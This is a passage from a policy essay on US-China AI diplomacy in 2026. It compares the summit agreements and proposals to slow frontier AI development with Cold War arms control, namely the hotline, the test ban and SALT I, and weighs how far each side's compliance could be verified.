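Opportunistic accounts best explain the agreements themselves. No laboratory in either country has had to change its plans because of Geneva, Lima, Washington or Shenzhen, and each summit gave two leaders something to announce. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the September visit as having more pomp than substance. A month later, officials were already discussing AI cooperation as a possible result to present at Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). But if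 companies drove the rivalry for profit, they should have resisted the slowdown that several of their heads backed in September 2026.

The direction of events fits the mutual escalation account. Within seven months the two governments went from agreeing to talk, to agreeing on a channel, to discussing military decisions. Ng quotes a consultant, George Chen, who thought that starting with easy subjects such as farm trade could build trust for harder ones. On AI the theory remains untested, because a government reassures its rival only by doing something an aggressor would avoid, and an aggressor could have made every one of these promises.

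For the same reason, the record cannot refute the American defensive account. A better test would be for one government to offer something it would regret offering if the other cheated. For example, Beijing could report an accident in one of its laboratories before anyone else noticed, or Washington could warn Beijing in advance about a model that could break into Chinese networks. China's reaction to such an offer from Washington would reveal much more about its intentions than another statement on human control.

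### The hotline, the test ban and SALT I

American and Soviet leaders signed several useful agreements while each side still blamed the other for the Cold War. The earliest grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the American government took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev, and both sides resorted to broadcasting proposals by radio. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, which opened that August. Leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when American and Soviet fleets were close to each other in the Mediterranean.

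The test ban followed within weeks. The two governments and Britain had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958 but could not agree on how to distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow would accept no more than three. In July 1963 the three governments dropped underground tests from the treaty and finished it in under two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from its own territory or with aircraft that sampled the air.

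The United States and the Soviet Union concluded SALT I, the first agreement to limit long-range nuclear weapons, in May 1972 after two and a half years of talks. One part limited each country to two missile-defence sites, and the other froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Satellites could count silos and see submarines under construction, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. A joint commission dealt with complaints in private. Nixon signed in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were docked.

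The US and Soviet governments signed the treaties without waiting for agreement on who was to blame for the Cold War. Historians were still arguing about it in 1972, when the Kolkos' revisionist history and Gaddis's answer to the revisionists both came out. The treaties contain no account of how the conflict began.

Three conditions helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach these agreements. The agreements were narrow, and negotiators narrowed them further whenever talks stalled. Each side could check the other's compliance without its permission. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and parents in many countries worried about radioactive fallout in milk.

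The results were narrow too. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. SALT I limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile and added thousands in the following years. These agreements made the arms race less dangerous in a few respects but did not stop it.

China stayed out of the 1963 test ban. Its government denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected the monopoly of the countries that already had the bomb, and in October 1964 China tested its own. A state that is behind has reason to see any limit as a plan to keep it behind, and Chinese diplomats can reach that conclusion without American influence.

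### Whether AI offers the same conditions

Narrow subjects for cooperation are easy to find. A good subject is one where each side would lose if the other ignored it, such as human control over nuclear weapons. A channel for communicating about incidents also qualifies, because a Chinese official who sees an AI system attacking a power grid needs to know quickly whether Washington ordered the attack.

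A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent for that channel than the Cold War hotline. The two countries agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The agreement specified which events counted and required the country where the accident happened to report it. The 2026 texts do neither. A government with an embarrassing accident will be tempted to keep quiet, as the Soviet government did after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, until monitors in Sweden detected the radiation two days later. A laboratory that lost control of a model would release no radiation for other countries to detect.

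A hotline is also useless if nobody answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Beijing has often suspended military contacts to show displeasure, most widely after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. The Soviet Union generally kept its channels open in a crisis because it thought that was when it needed them. An agreement to keep the AI channel open whatever else happens would therefore be more useful than another round of talks about risks.

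AI mostly fails to meet the condition of verification. Satellites can see a large data centre as easily as a missile silo, and its power supply gives a fair idea of its size. But from above it looks the same whether engineers are training a dangerous model, serving customers or forecasting the weather. An inspector who went inside and examined the model could learn the secrets that the company most wants to protect. Anyone who has a model's weights can also copy them to other machines within hours, which is impossible with a missile. So an agreement could limit the size of data centres, or the number of chips in them, with some confidence, but a limit on models' capabilities would depend on trust. SALT I had the same weakness on a smaller scale, since the negotiators counted launchers because they could see them and left out warheads, which were hidden.

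Rendall and colleagues suggest that very advanced AI might itself offer a way out of the rivalry, by helping to monitor arms control agreements and perhaps even by allowing governments to make commitments they could not later break. But someone would first have to build the monitoring system, and both sides would have to trust it.

Promises of human control partly avoid the verification problem. Outsiders cannot check whether a person makes the decision, but generals have their own reasons not to hand it to a machine, and a promise that both sides would keep anyway needs little checking. Such a promise also changes little, except in a crisis or an arms race in which one side begins to think that humans are too slow.

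People disagree about whether China and the United States face a shared danger from AI. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement in Beijing saying that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the one danger of an AI race that earlier arms races did not have, and it would hurt the winner as much as the loser. But Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, while Xi speaks of keeping it under control. The Cuban missile crisis convinced Kennedy and Khrushchev of their shared danger in thirteen days. No AI event has yet done the same for Trump and Xi, and a plan for cooperation that depends on a disaster is a weak one.

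### Proposals to slow down

Several proposals in 2026 went beyond talking. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Asking for the ability to slow down is more modest than asking for a pause, and two governments that distrust each other could work on the tools separately.

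Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more specific about China in his September essay. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", and also that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its chip controls, ABC News reports. These positions are consistent from an American AI company's perspective, because a larger lead gives American companies more time to spend on safety without being overtaken and more to offer in a bargain.

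The two parts of the essay's proposal look different from Beijing, where the second seems to be a condition for getting the first. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions". An actual Cold War proposal met the same difficulty in 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the inspections and punishments were working. Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan, since it would have had to open its country to inspectors while the Americans kept their monopoly. Stalin would probably have built his bomb whatever the terms, so the plan's failure proves less than either side's admirers think, but it does show how a proposal that one country considers generous can look like a trap to a country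 that is behind.

In November Amodei set out rules for American companies, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The main strength of these rules is that they don't need China's consent. But a company that reached such a model twice a year would lose four to six months a year. Ferguson thought in 2026 that China needed some months to match the best American models, so on these assumptions a delay that only Americans observed could use up most of the lead within a year.

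That calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because it assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep their speed while the Americans slowed down. To the extent that they learn by distilling American models, they would slow down too. Washington could also adopt the wait for only six months and renew it only if Beijing imposed a similar one, much as China now extends the suspension of its mineral controls by a couple of months at a time. But each side would have to check whether the other was waiting, and satellites could not detect a laboratory secretly using its new model for research.

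Views of these proposals depend less on who started the rivalry than one might expect. An American who blames Beijing can support outside testing because it makes American models safer, and one who blames Washington can worry that waiting would give the lead to a government with no free press to expose its cheating. The account matters where the plan needs China's cooperation. Amodei assumes that pressure will get Beijing to negotiate. That is a good strategy if Beijing wants an advantage and has to be shown that it can't get one. If Beijing is acting out of fear, pressure may lead it to expand its chip programme instead.

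### Agreeing without settling who began it

Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told reporters before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi needed only to "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries". They can do this without agreeing on who started the rivalry. An agreement on incidents would require the two governments to share a view of what could go wrong next, which they can also do while blaming each other for starting it.

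The negotiators seem to have set aside the question of who started the rivalry. In the summit outcomes that China published in September, the two presidents recalled that their countries had been allies in the Second World War and "fought side by side". They chose history they agreed on instead of arguing about 2017 or 2022. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) found that the summit had launched the dialogue on AI but left the competition over technology unresolved.

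Doing this with vague words is risky. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that "strategic stability" meant different things to each. She called the result a "mutually useful ambiguity". Three days after signing SALT I, Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to a similarly ambiguous page of Basic Principles that promised restraint and equality. Americans took it to mean that Moscow would stop looking for advantages in the developing world. Soviet leaders took it as recognition that they were now an equal power, free to help their friends there. When they did so in Angola in 1975, many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union had broken its word.

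SALT I's launcher limits also led to complaints, but the joint commission could examine them one at a time, and both governments kept observing the limits after the five years ran out. The Basic Principles were worded loosely enough that the two governments could use them to resume their quarrel about who was the aggressor. "Human control" and "incident" are similarly loose. If a Chinese drone swarm one day sinks a ship after an officer has pressed a single button, Washington and Beijing will disagree about whether that counts as human control, and each will interpret the sinking according to its old account of the other's character.

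Views about who started the rivalry also affect who seems obliged to move first. If Washington started it, it seems fair for Washington to lift its controls before China gives anything in return, and if Beijing did, for Beijing to prove its good faith first. The archives that might settle who started it will not open in time to help. But the two governments avoided the question in October 2025, when each suspended a measure at about the same time. The 1963 test ban also bound its three original parties on the same day. An AI agreement could do the same, provided that each side gives up something the other can see.
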